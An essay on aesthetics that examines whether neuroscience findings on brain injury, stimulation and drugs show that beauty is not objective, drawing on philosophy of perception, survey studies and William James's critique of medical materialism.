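# Does the Brain Basis of Perception Show That Beauty Is Not Objective? The Argument from Illusion and Injury

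## What does the argument say, and what would it mean for beauty to be objective?

Beauty is a quality that people attribute to paintings, music, faces, landscapes and even mathematical proofs. In aesthetics, the branch of philosophy that studies art and taste, philosophers have long disagreed about whether beauty is in the things themselves or supplied by the people who admire them. Brain research now figures in this dispute, because perceiving beauty depends on the brain and some writers conclude from this that beauty is not really in the things people find beautiful. Semir Zeki, a neurobiologist at University College London, told reporters that the time had come "for neurobiology to tackle these fundamental questions", according to Scientific American's *Brain on beauty shows the same pattern for art and music*.

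Suppose a woman has a painting of a harbour on her wall and has found it beautiful for twenty years. Then she has a stroke. Afterwards she sees well enough: she can name the colours, count the boats and recognise the picture as hers. But it looks flat to her. Nobody has touched the canvas. A real case of this kind concerns music. Belfi and colleagues, in *Musical anhedonia after focal brain damage* (2017), describe a radio announcer who, after a brain injury, no longer felt the intense emotion that certain Rachmaninoff preludes used to give him, although he could still perceive music normally. (They also found that such losses are very uncommon.)

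If the stroke took away the beauty but left the painting unchanged, one might conclude that the beauty was never in the painting. At least three different arguments have this conclusion.

### Three arguments from the brain

The argument from implementation starts from the fact that the brain does the perceiving.

1. Processes in the brain carry out every perception of beauty.
2. If processes in the brain carry out the perception of a quality, then the things people perceive do not have that quality.
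3. So the things people perceive as beautiful are not beautiful.

Hardly anyone doubts premise 1, so the argument depends on premise 2. No brain scan supports premise 2, since a scan records what happens in the perceiver, not what the painting is like. The premise is also very strong, because it would apply to the frame's rectangular shape, which we also use the brain to perceive.

The argument from distortion starts from changes like the one the woman went through.

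1. Injury, drugs and illusions can change how beautiful a thing seems while the thing stays the same.
2. If a quality can seem to come and go while the thing stays the same, the thing never had it.
3. So beautiful-seeming things never had any beauty.

A careful defender would probably replace premise 2 with the weaker claim that nothing makes the woman's experience before the stroke a better guide to the painting than her experience after it. This claim is more plausible, but it needs its own argument, and neurology alone does not provide one.

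The argument from production drops the painting altogether.

1. A suitable brain state could yield an experience of beauty by itself, with nothing beautiful present.
2. Whatever is true of the experience in that case is true of every experience of beauty.
3. So beauty is only ever in the brain.

This resembles a much older argument about perception in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) sets out the argument from hallucination. According to this argument, a person who hallucinates is not directly presented with any ordinary object, and the same account must apply to accurate perception, so nobody is ever directly presented with ordinary objects. Philosophers dispute the middle step. But even someone who accepts the whole argument has only reached a conclusion about what people are *directly* aware of. It doesn't show that the snow-covered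 churchyard in the encyclopedia's example is unreal, and concluding that beauty is unreal would take another premise.

Four terms from the philosophy of perception make these arguments easier to follow. An *appearance* is how a thing looks, sounds or otherwise seems to a given kind of perceiver, from a given position and in given conditions. In an *illusion*, a person perceives a real object but it seems to have a quality it lacks, as when a white wall looks yellow in unusual lighting. A *hallucination* is an experience that resembles perception but has no corresponding object. *Misperception* is perceiving a thing as having a quality it lacks, or failing to perceive a quality it has.

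A perception can be illusory or mistaken only if there is some fact about the object that it gets wrong. The wall's yellow look is an illusion only because the wall is white. So anyone who says the stroke *distorted* the woman's perception of the painting has already accepted that there is a fact about its beauty to get wrong. A sceptic about beauty should say only that the painting came to look different to her.

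### Three senses of "objective"

How much any of these arguments would prove also depends on what "objective" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

A quality is *mind-independent* if a thing would have it whatever anyone felt or thought about it. Shelley, in *Is Beauty Subjective?* (2025), gives the example of Planet Nine, a large planet that may orbit the Sun in the outer solar system. Astronomers disagree about whether it exists, but none of them thinks its existence is subjective. If it exists, it has a certain mass, and having that mass does not consist in any effect on observers.

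A quality is *response-dependent* if it consists in a thing's power to produce a certain response in certain perceivers under certain conditions. The disgusting smell of carrion is an example. If humans had the noses and stomachs of vultures, carrion would not disgust them, so its disgustingness is not mind-independent. But the quality still belongs to the carrion, because a carcass, unlike a fresh apple, has the power to disgust humans even if no human ever walks past it.

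In the weakest sense, *correctness*, a judgement is objective if it can be right or wrong. Judgements about which chess moves are legal are objective in this sense, since a player who thinks an illegal move is legal is mistaken. The illegality of a move is not mind-independent, because people invented the rules. It is also not a power to produce some reaction, because a move can be illegal even when both players and everyone watching are happy with it.

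If beauty is mind-independent, judgements about it can be correct or incorrect, but this can also be true if beauty depends on minds. Pietroiusti notes in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism* that, according to many philosophers, two people who contradict each other about aesthetic properties cannot both be correct if those properties are objective, but the same might hold even if they are not. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that beauty depends on minds but that people can still be wrong about it. Bonard, Cova and Humbert-Droz, in *De gustibus est disputandum* (2022), read Hume as holding that the taste of ideal judges determines which judgements are correct, so everyone else can be mistaken. Shelley likewise doubts that beauty is objective in the way Planet Nine is, and suspects that it is objective in some more moderate sense.

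So showing that beauty is not mind-independent is very different from showing that nobody can be mistaken about it. Many people who defend the objectivity of beauty would readily give up mind-independence. On a response-dependent view, for instance, the harbour painting may still have its power to delight suitable viewers, and the woman may no longer be a suitable viewer.

### A published version of the argument

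Nadal, Gallardo and Marty (2017) put forward one version of the argument in a neuroscience journal, in *Commentary: Neural substrates of embodied natural beauty and social endowed beauty*. They were responding to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who had used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow in the brain as a sign of activity, to explore whether beauty is a quality of objects or something people attribute to them. Participants judged whether unfamiliar ancient Chinese characters were beautiful or ugly. Half the characters were pictographs, which outline a concrete object, and half were ideographs, which stand for abstract social concepts. Zhang and colleagues found widespread brain activity common to both types of character and some activity specific to each. They took the type-specific activity as a sign of two kinds of beauty, one based on features of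 the object and the other on social meaning.

The commentary's reply to this is convincing. The pictographs were representational and the ideographs abstract, and that difference is probably enough to explain the scans. Zhang and colleagues assumed but did not show that participants judged pictographs by their shapes and ideographs by their meanings.

But Nadal, Gallardo and Marty then go much further. Their target is "naïve realism", which they define as a package of three beliefs: that colour, form and sound are attributes of objects; that stimuli drive perception; and that cognition has the general function of representing the world accurately. They hold that the basic facts of perception refute the package, and that beauty, if anything, is "an attribute of our experience of objects". Their reasoning mixes laboratory results with philosophical claims:

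| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The colour a person sees in a patch does not correspond to the light the patch reflects | Finding |
| So colour, form and sound are attributes of experience, not of objects | Philosophy |
| The brain predicts its input and compares the predictions with what arrives | Findings, generalised into a theory |
| Cognition serves to bring meaning to the world, not to represent it accurately | Philosophy |
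| Judging beauty relies on the same circuits that value food, sex and money | Finding |
| Expectations, expertise and context affect how people value an object | Finding |
| So beauty is an attribute of experience | Philosophy |

The evidence about colour comes mainly from colour constancy and simultaneous contrast. In colour constancy, a surface keeps roughly the same apparent colour when the lighting changes. In simultaneous contrast, a patch changes its apparent colour when its surroundings change. These effects show that perceived colour depends on more than the intensity and wavelength of the light from one spot, but they do not rule out colour being a property of the surface. Constancy could even be evidence that it is one, since the surface stays the same while the light varies, though philosophers of colour dispute this. The claim that form is also only an attribute of experience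 is bolder still, because it would mean that the pictographs in the experiment had no outlines of their own.

The claims about prediction also need a further step to reach the argument's conclusion. A brain that checks its predictions against incoming signals can correct them, so predictive processing is compatible with perception that is mostly accurate. Because naïve realism combines several beliefs, someone can give up the belief that stimuli drive perception, and accept that perception is active and full of guesswork, while still believing that objects have colours and shapes.

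Nadal and Skov have since developed the point about shared circuits in *The sensory valuation account of aesthetic experience*, arguing that aesthetic experience is rooted in general mechanisms for evaluating pleasure that other animals share. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) cites some work linking aesthetic appreciation to the default mode network, a set of brain regions. The researchers suggest that this link may reflect a kind of self-reflection distinctive of aesthetic responses. Even if Nadal and his co-authors are right that humans have no special sense of beauty, beauty could still exist, just as counterfeit coins exist although humans have no special sense for them. The finding counts against an eighteenth-century theory of how people detect beauty, but it leaves open whether there is any beauty to detect.

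The influence of expectation and context is probably the most relevant evidence in the commentary, because it counts against the idea that an object's features alone trigger the judgement. But it does not show that the features contribute nothing, which the argument would need to establish to rule out response-dependent beauty too.

### Do people think beauty is objective?

Defenders of objective beauty have often appealed to common sense. They reason that people argue about novels and films as though one side were right, so ordinary thought must take beauty to be a matter of fact. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola et al., 2019) tested this claim about ordinary thought by asking 2,392 people in 19 countries to describe something they found very beautiful, and then to imagine meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7% answered that one of the two people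 was correct and the other was not. Another 41% answered that both were correct, and 52% that neither was, because it makes no sense to talk about correctness in such a situation. The share who answered that only one person was correct ranged from 4.8% in Europe to 22% in South and Southeast Asia, and it was the least popular answer in every region.

One worry is that "I find this beautiful" and "I don't" can both be true, since each speaker reports a personal reaction. Cova and colleagues checked this with 214 US participants. When two people disagreed about whether a distant tower was round, 70.2% of participants said that only one of them was correct, compared with 13% when the disagreement was about a painting. Another 103 participants read a blunter exchange, in which one person said "This painting is beautiful" and the other flatly denied it, and the figure for the painting rose to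 23.3%. The wording therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the tower and the painting.

The result changed more in a later study by Cova. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked who said something true or false instead of who was correct, and 40% answered that only one person said something true, while 39% said that both did. When the disagreement was about whether something was steel, 71% answered that only one person said something true. It is not clear why the result changed so much, since asking about truth had made almost no difference in the 2019 follow-ups, but 7% looks like a low estimate.

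Questionnaires may also measure the wrong thing. In *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test* (2024), Contesi, Terrone and colleagues object that aestheticians already knew that people *profess* subjectivism. They say the puzzle is that the same people also argue, defer to experts and dismiss some opinions as absurd. Some evidence of such behaviour comes from Bonard and colleagues, who found that 93% of 241 US participants had at some point said or thought that one person had better taste than another, though a quarter of that 93% defined good taste as liking the things they themselves like. Pietroiusti replies that behaving as if beauty were objective does not make a belief implicit, and that at least one prominent realist, Nick Zangwill, does say ordinary people think a judgement of beauty and its opposite cannot both be correct. Cova and colleagues tested something close to this.

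The survey seems to undermine one argument for objective beauty, which starts from a conviction most people supposedly share. As Cova and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that beauty is not objective. It is also weak evidence about response-dependence, since a respondent who answered that both people were correct might think that the object has a power to delight some viewers and not others. The survey is slightly awkward for Nadal, Gallardo and Marty, who treat naïve realism as an intuitive error for science to correct, because most respondents did not express that error about beauty.

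Another of Cova's results is more relevant to the woman and her painting. He described someone who judges the Eiffel Tower beautiful, either while high on drugs or while unimpaired. Participants were less likely to call the judgement true, and more likely to call it false, when the drugs had caused the experience. In five studies from 2022, James Andow similarly found that people who do not hold realist beliefs still think aesthetic judgements can be mistaken. People who reason this way distrust the judgement because of the drug. In the argument from distortion, the drug is instead a reason to doubt that the tower has any beauty to judge.

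## How do injury, brain stimulation and drugs change the experience of beauty?

The argument from distortion starts from the claim that changes in the brain can change how beautiful a thing seems while the thing stays the same. This is true in at least some cases, but many of the studies are small, an attempt to replicate two electrical stimulation results failed, and different brain changes affect quite different parts of the experience.

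Ideally, researchers would ask people to rate some paintings or songs, alter their brains, and then ask them again. Researchers who study stimulation and drugs can do roughly this, but those who study injury almost never can, because nobody knows in advance who will have a stroke. Instead, they compare patients with healthy people of a similar age or rely on patients' memories of their earlier tastes.

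Researchers also measure different things. Some ask how beautiful a picture is, while others ask how pleasant it is, how much people like it or how much they would pay for a song. The answers probably agree most of the time, but someone can find a piece of music beautiful and be too tired to enjoy it.

### Brain scans

A scan records brain activity during an experience of beauty, so it can't by itself show that the activity causes the experience. But researchers have used scans to choose which regions to stimulate, and scans are the main evidence for the idea that the brain has a "beauty centre".

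In *Toward A Brain-Based Theory of Beauty*, Ishizu and Zeki (2011) scanned the brains of 21 people while they looked at 30 paintings and listened to 30 excerpts of music, each for 16 seconds. Participants rated each one beautiful, indifferent or ugly. Ishizu and Zeki then compared brain activity during the beautiful and ugly items, separately for paintings and music. Only one region of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was more active for beautiful items than ugly ones in both comparisons. It was part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes and also responds to other pleasures and rewards. Activity there was higher when people gave higher ratings. Ishizu and Zeki concluded that, as far as brain activity is concerned, there is a single faculty of beauty that both sight and hearing can engage.

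Each participant's own ratings determined which items counted as beautiful. Two participants could therefore have disagreed about every painting and still have produced the same result. The experiment is evidence about what happens when people find things beautiful, but it can't show whether those things have anything in common or whether any participant was right about them.

Conway and Rehding (2013), in *Neuroaesthetics and the Trouble with Beauty*, also doubt that the medial orbitofrontal cortex has much to do with beauty in particular. Activity there rises when people assign value to options without being asked about beauty, and other researchers have linked the region to impulse control and moral decisions. Activity in the region therefore does not by itself show that someone is experiencing beauty. Conway and Rehding add that participants in such experiments have to choose from what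 the researchers provide, which might not include anything they find truly beautiful, so on their view the experiments measure preference.

Larger analyses have not identified a single region either. Scientific American's *How the Brain Responds to Beauty* describes a meta-analysis by researchers at Tsinghua University and their colleagues, which pooled 49 imaging studies of 982 participants who had looked at either faces or visual art. Beautiful faces and beautiful art were each reliably associated with activity in certain regions, but the two sets of regions hardly overlapped. By contrast, Brown (2011) combined 93 studies covering four senses and found that the most consistently active region was the right anterior insula, which researchers usually associate with perceiving the state of one's own body.

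A 2026 experiment suggests that the results differ so much partly because judging a painting involves at least two separate processes. In *How our sense of beauty takes shape in the brain*, Vantansever, Stamatakis and Liang report showing 96 traditional Chinese watercolours to 34 volunteers in an unusually powerful scanner and collecting ratings afterwards. They analysed the ratings with collaborative filtering, the method streaming services use to predict what a customer will like from patterns in many customers' choices. The analysis produced two dimensions, one running from pictures of figures to pictures of landscapes and the other from disliked pictures to liked ones. The researchers could decode the content of a picture from activity along the visual pathways, and how much people liked it from activity in deeper regions that handle reward.

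The experiment used art from only one tradition, so the same two dimensions might not appear with, say, abstract sculpture. Vantansever and colleagues also found a different pattern in people with expertise in visual art. They suggest that training changes how the brain represents beauty, but people whose brains already responded differently might have been more likely to take up art. Still, if seeing what is in a picture and enjoying it are partly separate in the brain, an injury might affect one but not the other, and there is some evidence that this happens.

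### Damage to the brain

If the medial orbitofrontal cortex were the centre of beauty, people who lost it should lose the ability to experience beauty. Strokes in this region are rare, but according to Conway and Rehding, the limited evidence suggests that they affect how people evaluate themselves, not their ability to experience beauty. This is a serious problem for the idea of a beauty centre, but not for the argument from distortion, which requires only that some injury changes the experience of beauty.

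Few group studies have examined how lesions (damaged regions of the brain) affect the appreciation of visual art. In *The right hemisphere in esthetic perception*, Bromberger, Sternschein and colleagues (2011) studied 20 people with damage to the right half of the brain. They used paintings from the Western canon but left out the artists' most popular works, which participants were more likely to know already. After learning what each term meant, participants rated the paintings on attributes such as depth and how abstract, symbolic, realistic or lifelike they were. The researchers then tested whether damage at each point in the brain was associated with unusual ratings.

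Damage in several parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes affected patients' ratings of abstractness, symbolism, realism and animacy in paintings, and damage in one frontal area affected their ratings of depth. However, the patients did not differ from healthy people of their age in which paintings they preferred. So patients can apparently misjudge some features of a painting while their overall preferences stay normal.

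This result is weaker evidence of unchanged taste than it may seem, because healthy people differ a lot in which paintings they like. If a man loved Monet before a stroke and Mondrian after it, his taste would still be well within the normal range, and a comparison with healthy people would miss the change. With 20 patients, the study could also have missed a modest difference between the groups.

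Boccia, Barbetti and colleagues (2017), in *Neuropsychology of Aesthetic Judgment of Ambiguous and Non-Ambiguous Artworks*, did find a difference. They tested 19 stroke patients in a Rome hospital, ten with damage to the left side of the brain and nine to the right, along with 20 healthy relatives of patients. Everyone rated the pleasantness of 40 pictures. Ten were portraits by Giuseppe Arcimboldo, the sixteenth-century painter who built faces out of fruit, books and other objects. The other 30 were realistic Renaissance portraits, still lifes, and altered Arcimboldos in which only the objects were recognisable.

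The patients with damage on the right liked the Arcimboldo portraits *more* than the healthy participants did, but the groups' ratings did not differ significantly for any other kind of picture. The patients were about as good as the others at recognising faces in the pictures, and Boccia and colleagues had excluded anyone whose deficits would have interfered with looking at art. They tentatively suggest that right-sided damage makes people attend to details at the expense of the whole, and that people enjoy Arcimboldo's portraits for their details. But the groups showed no difference on a separate test of attention to details and wholes, perhaps because it measured only accuracy and not speed.

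I would not put much weight on any explanation yet<br>

because nine patients are very few, and the result might be due to chance. Four kinds of picture gave four chances to find a difference, and the one that appeared (p = 0.02) would not survive the simplest statistical correction for this. When Boccia and colleagues looked at individuals, two patients with right-sided damage and two with left-sided damage liked the Arcimboldos unusually strongly, and none of the four had a deficit on any of the perceptual tests. They may simply have been people who liked Arcimboldo before their strokes.

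Single cases can be more informative here because the patients themselves noticed a change. The radio announcer who lost his feeling for Rachmaninoff, for example, seems to have lost nothing else. *When the feeling's gone* (Griffiths et al., 2004) traces the loss to a stroke that damaged his left insula and amygdala, regions involved in emotion.

Sellal and colleagues describe a different kind of change in *Dramatic changes in artistic preference after left temporal lobectomy* (2003). After surgeons removed part of a man's left temporal lobe to treat his epilepsy, he lost interest in the rock music he used to enjoy and came to like Celtic music and Corsican polyphonic singing. His taste in books and paintings changed too, but he still enjoyed art.

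In another case the damage affected perception itself. *The Case of the Colorblind Painter* (1987), by Oliver Sacks and Robert Wasserman, describes a painter who saw everything in black, white and grey after a car accident at the age of 65. His own brightly coloured paintings now looked meaningless to him, and food looked so unpleasant that he closed his eyes to eat. But he began to paint in black and white, and in a later version of the essay Sacks reported that the painter came to value his new way of seeing and no longer wanted his colour vision back.

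People with prosopometamorphopsia, a rare condition, see faces as distorted. Mello and colleagues studied a 58-year-old man with it in *Visualising facial distortions in prosopometamorphopsia* (2024). Faces looked stretched to him, with deep grooves in the forehead, cheeks and chin, but only when the person was physically present. Photographs of faces looked normal, so the researchers could edit a photograph of someone in the room until the man said it matched what he saw.

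Doctors write up cases like these because they are striking, so we can learn very little from them about what usually happens after an injury. Accidents and surgery also change people's lives in other ways. The man who had the lobectomy might have explored new music partly because he was recovering from a long illness, although a change in several arts at once makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

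### Stable preferences in dementia

Dementia causes widespread brain damage, yet some preferences seem to survive it. Andrea Halpern, a psychologist, and her colleagues asked people with dementia to judge the same pictures on two occasions. Boccia and colleagues, summarising this and related work, report that in two studies people with Alzheimer's disease judged paintings consistently one or two weeks apart, even though they failed to recognise the paintings the second time. People with frontotemporal dementia were also consistent over two weeks, despite severe language problems.

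The patients with Alzheimer's disease responded similarly both times, and they can't have done so by remembering their earlier answers. Something about the paintings, together with something lasting about the patients, must have produced the similar responses. Preferences were stable for painted portraits, painted landscapes and photographs of landscapes, but not for photographs of faces.

These studies count against the idea that a damaged brain judges beauty more or less at random. But they do not show that dementia leaves taste unchanged, because all the tests took place after the disease had begun. A woman whose taste changed completely in the first years of her illness could still give the same new answers in both weeks.

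### Electrical and magnetic stimulation

Stimulation lets researchers compare people's ratings before and after a change in the brain. In transcranial direct current stimulation, they pass a weak current between two electrodes on the scalp, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Neurons under the positive electrode (the anode) generally become more excitable and those under the negative electrode (the cathode) less excitable, although this is less certain outside the region that controls movement. For comparison, other participants receive sham stimulation, in which the current stops after a few seconds. They feel the same initial itching, so they can't easily tell it from real stimulation.

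Two experiments with this method seemed to show that a current can change how beautiful pictures look. Zaira Cattaneo and her colleagues placed the anode over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the side of the forehead, and found that 12 participants liked figurative images more afterwards. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Nakamura and Kawabata (2015) asked participants to rate 90 abstract paintings for beauty and, separately, for ugliness, before and after 15 minutes of stimulation. They reported that beauty ratings fell.

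Nakamura and Kawabata analysed results from 45 students in three groups of 15. One group had the cathode over the middle of the forehead, one had the anode there, and one received sham stimulation. Ratings of the paintings' beauty fell in the cathode group compared with both other groups, but ratings of their ugliness did not change in any group. The result is uncertain because the groups were small and the experimenter knew who was receiving which kind of stimulation. The second electrode was over a region that controls movement, so it is also unclear which of the two regions was responsible.

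In *Testing the Reproducibility of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, Takahashi and Yotsumoto (2022) tried to reproduce both results. They had 31 people rate 185 photographs of landscapes, objects and city scenes, and sorted the photographs into four levels of beauty in case stimulation affected only some levels. They then ran one experiment with Nakamura and Kawabata's electrode positions and another with Cattaneo's, analysing data from 29 people in each. Every participant came twice, once for real stimulation and once for sham, and rated 40 photographs before the stimulation and 40 others after.

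Neither experiment produced a reliable change at any level of beauty. With Cattaneo's electrode positions, the changes after real and sham stimulation never differed by more than about 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 10. With Nakamura and Kawabata's positions, the largest difference was about 0.3 points, for photographs that were fairly beautiful to begin with, and could easily have been due to chance. Takahashi and Yotsumoto also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. In the attempt to reproduce the drop in beauty ratings, all the Bayes factors favoured no effect. Stimulation aimed at the orbitofrontal cortex, in a further experiment with 30 people, did not change ratings either.

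These were not exact repetitions. Nakamura and Kawabata used abstract paintings, not photographs, and their electrodes were smaller, so the same current was more concentrated. A real effect might depend on such details. But effects that appear in small experiments and disappear in larger ones are often not real, and Takahashi and Yotsumoto point out that researchers may have published their successes and not their failures. Neither of the original results is a reliable basis for a conclusion about beauty.

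Magnetic stimulation is more precise. A coil held over the scalp produces brief magnetic pulses that disrupt or, with some settings, enhance activity in an area one or two centimetres across. *Neural correlates of visual aesthetic appreciation* (Cattaneo, 2019) reviews experiments with this method. In one, Cattaneo's group targeted V5, a region that processes motion. Damage to this region can leave people unable to see movement. Participants without training in art said whether each painting looked static or dynamic and whether they liked it. They described fewer paintings as dynamic when the pulses were aimed at V5 than when the pulses were aimed at a control site at the top of the head. They also liked fewer of the abstract paintings, but liked the figurative paintings as often as before.

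Cattaneo suggests that untrained viewers of abstract art rely on features such as colour and apparent movement because there are no people or objects to attend to. Disrupting the perception of one of these features would then remove a larger part of what they liked. This is plausible, and it means the participants may have liked the abstract paintings less because they saw less in them, rather than because the current directly reduced their enjoyment.

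Experiments on how people judge bodies are harder to interpret. In work that Cattaneo also reviews, Calvo-Merino and colleagues stimulated the extrastriate body area, a visual region that responds to bodies. Participants became less sensitive to aesthetic differences between a dancer's postures, but not between scrambled versions of the same images. Cazzato and colleagues stimulated the same area and found that people tended to like bodies of the opposite sex more. In one of their two experiments, the stimulation affected liking without affecting judgements of how heavy the bodies were, but the two experiments did not entirely agree. Cattaneo warns that low statistical power and a lack of replication are problems for the field generally.

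Magnetic stimulation can apparently also change musical pleasure in both directions. Mas-Herrero, Dagher and Zatorre, in *Modulating musical reward sensitivity up and down with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2018), targeted the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which connects to deeper reward regions. Compared with sham stimulation, a pattern of pulses that excites this pathway increased people's pleasure in music, their bodily arousal and how much money they would spend on it. A pattern that inhibits the pathway reduced all three. The sample was small, but opposite effects from opposite kinds of stimulation are harder to explain as general discomfort or distraction.

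*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man called Mr B. Surgeons implanted electrodes near part of his brain's reward system to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had been a moderate fan of the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch popular music. Some months after the operation, he heard a Johnny Cash song and was deeply moved, and from then on he wanted to listen to almost nothing else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

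The patient's return to his old favourites whenever a battery failed makes it more likely that the stimulation caused the change. If he had simply discovered Johnny Cash, he would presumably have kept liking him. But this was one patient, and the stimulation also relieved his disorder and changed how he felt in general. If the electrodes were acting directly on musical taste, it is also odd that he came to prefer just one singer. More likely, they made him more responsive to music, or to rewards of many kinds, and Johnny Cash happened to be playing.

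### Drugs

Drug experiments come closest to the ideal design, because each participant can take the drug and a placebo on different days without knowing which is which. Ferreri and colleagues did this with 27 healthy people in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019). In three sessions, participants took levodopa, which the brain converts into the signalling chemical dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine's effects; and a placebo. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both their pleasure in music and their willingness to spend money on it, while risperidone reduced both.

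This is probably the clearest demonstration that a change in the brain can alter the enjoyment of an unchanged piece of music. It's less clear whether the music also seemed more or less beautiful. A person on risperidone might say that a song is as beautiful as ever but that they aren't enjoying it much today. Ferreri and colleagues were studying reward, so they didn't need to separate enjoyment from perceived beauty, but anyone making the argument from distortion does.

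LSD seems to affect something else, the personal meaning people find in music. Preller and colleagues, in *The Fabric of Meaning and Subjective Effects in LSD-Induced States Depend on Serotonin 2A Receptor Activation* (2017), played about twenty healthy volunteers a mix of songs that already had personal meaning for them and songs that had none. On LSD, the volunteers found meaning in songs that had meant nothing to them. The effect disappeared when they took ketanserin, which blocks one type of serotonin receptor, before the LSD.

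People on LSD generally know they have taken it, so expectations may have influenced their answers. Ketanserin does not fully solve this problem, because it also blocks most of LSD's other effects, and participants would have noticed their absence. Finding a song meaningful also differs from finding it beautiful, although for many people the two are close.

The experience of beauty can change without drugs. Brielmann and Pelli gave people a distracting task while they experienced things such as images they had chosen as beautiful, and concluded from the effect on their ratings that beauty requires thought. Luoto (2017), in *Beauty Requires Thought*, a commentary on their experiment, objects that in one version 55% of participants still called their chosen image definitely beautiful while distracted. Whether or not beauty requires thought, ordinary distraction can change how beautiful the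 same image seems to the same person. The neurological evidence is more interesting because it shows which parts of the experience can change separately.

### Loss of input, loss of feeling and change of preference

Luoto divides the response to beauty into sensory, cognitive and emotional parts, and suggests that a person could lose any two without completely losing the ability to appreciate beauty. This goes well beyond the evidence, since the patients Bromberger and colleagues studied had lost only part of one. To assess the argument from distortion, it is more useful to ask whether a person has stopped perceiving some of the object's features, stopped responding to them with the usual feeling, or started to like different things.

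| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Perceptual input | The painter's loss of colour; the man who saw stretched faces; magnetic stimulation of V5 in the experiment Cattaneo describes |
| Feeling | The radio announcer; levodopa and risperidone; magnetic stimulation and musical pleasure |
| Preference | The man who had the lobectomy; Mr B. and Johnny Cash; possibly the patients of Boccia and colleagues who liked Arcimboldo |

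Some cases fit more than one row. The painter first lost colour vision and then, over several years, came to prefer a world without colour. The effect of LSD doesn't fit neatly into any row, because the listeners heard the same songs but attributed a new meaning to them.

A loss of perceptual input gives the argument from distortion very little support. If a painting's beauty depends on its colours, a man who can't see them is in a poor position to judge it, like someone listening to a string quartet through a wall. People who think that beauty is in the painting should expect his experience to change. Similarly, in the V5 experiment, people who saw less movement in abstract paintings also liked fewer of them, as one would expect if their liking was partly a response to how the paintings looked.

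A loss of feeling is harder to explain in this way. As far as anyone could tell, the radio announcer heard everything in the preludes that he used to hear. If their beauty were an audible quality like pitch or tempo, he should have been able to hear it too. So his case is some evidence against the idea that people simply perceive beauty with their eyes and ears. But it is compatible with a response-dependent view, since he may no longer be a suitable listener, and with the view that people detect beauty *through* feeling, since he would then have lost his means of detecting it. And if he still judged the preludes to be beautiful while feeling nothing, their beauty had not seemed to disappear.

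Changes of preference seem to support the sceptic most, because nobody can point to anything the person has lost. The man who had the lobectomy could hear both rock and Corsican singing, and he could enjoy music before and after the operation. It would be strange to call one of his tastes a malfunction just because surgery caused the change. This fits the more careful version of the argument, which claims that nothing makes a person's experience before the change a better guide to beauty than their experience after it.

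But people can change what they prefer without changing their minds about what is beautiful. They tire of songs they still admire, and choose one record over another without thinking the other is bad. The reports of changed taste mostly describe what people chose to listen to, read or look at. Mr B., for example, stopped playing the Rolling Stones, but he may have thought their music was as good as ever. To show that a change in the brain had reversed a judgement of beauty, researchers would need to find someone who once called a particular thing beautiful and now denies that it is.

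## Does it count against a perception that the brain carries it out?

The argument from implementation relies only on the fact that the brain carries out every perception of beauty, not on the effects of strokes, drugs or electrodes. William James, an American psychologist and philosopher, argued against a very similar argument about religion more than a century ago.

### James on medical materialism

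In the first of his Edinburgh lectures of 1901 and 1902, published as *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), James criticised what he called "medical materialism", the habit of dismissing people's beliefs by pointing to the state of their bodies. A medical materialist would say that Alfred believes in immortality because he has an emotional temperament, that William is gloomy about the universe because his liver is sluggish, and that Saint Paul's vision on the road to Damascus was "a discharging lesion of the occipital cortex", roughly a seizure at the back of the brain.

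James did not dispute the diagnoses, and he was willing to assume that every mental state depends on some bodily process. But in that case the atheist's opinions depend on the body too. James said, "Scientific theories are organically conditioned just as much as religious emotions are", and he added that the same goes for our "dis-beliefs". So if a bodily cause were enough to discredit a belief, it would also discredit medical materialism.

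The same reply works for beauty. Suppose the woman with the harbour painting thinks it is beautiful, and her brother thinks nothing is. If he points out that her medial orbitofrontal cortex is active when she looks at the painting, she could answer that some part of his brain is active when he denies that it is beautiful, and neither of them would yet have said anything about the painting.

James noticed that people who argue this way often fall back on a claim that is true but useless. Some writers of his time explained religion as a by-product of sexuality. When challenged, they replied that the sex organs at least contribute chemicals to the blood, which nourishes the brain. James answered that, by that reasoning, religion depends just as much on the spleen, the pancreas and the kidneys. The experience of beauty depends on the kidneys too, but this tells us little about paintings.

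However, James allowed that a bodily cause could count against a belief if someone had already worked out a "psycho-physical theory" linking particular kinds of bodily process with kinds of value. His own example of fever shows how this might work. He thought that we distrust feverish ideas because they are unpleasant or because we reject them once we recover, not because of the fever itself. For all we know, he said, 104° Fahrenheit might be a better temperature for discovering truths. He was probably too generous to fever, since a high temperature can make people confused and is therefore a reason to double-check a patient's arithmetic. But doctors could learn that fever causes such mistakes only because they had a separate way of checking the sums.

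A similar theory of beauty would say which brain processes produce mistaken judgements of beauty. To develop one, researchers would first need to know which judgements were mistaken. Ishizu and Zeki sorted paintings and music by each participant's own ratings, so their brain scans can't show this. And a sceptic who starts by assuming that every judgement of beauty is mistaken can't use the resulting theory to prove it.

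### The parity argument

James defended one set of beliefs by comparing them with others. The parity argument makes a similar comparison between the qualities that people perceive:

1. If neural implementation shows that nothing is beautiful, it also shows that nothing moves, that space has no left side and that no group of things is larger than another, because the brain carries out those perceptions too.
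2. But things do move, space does have a left side and some groups are larger than others.
3. So neural implementation does not show that nothing is beautiful.

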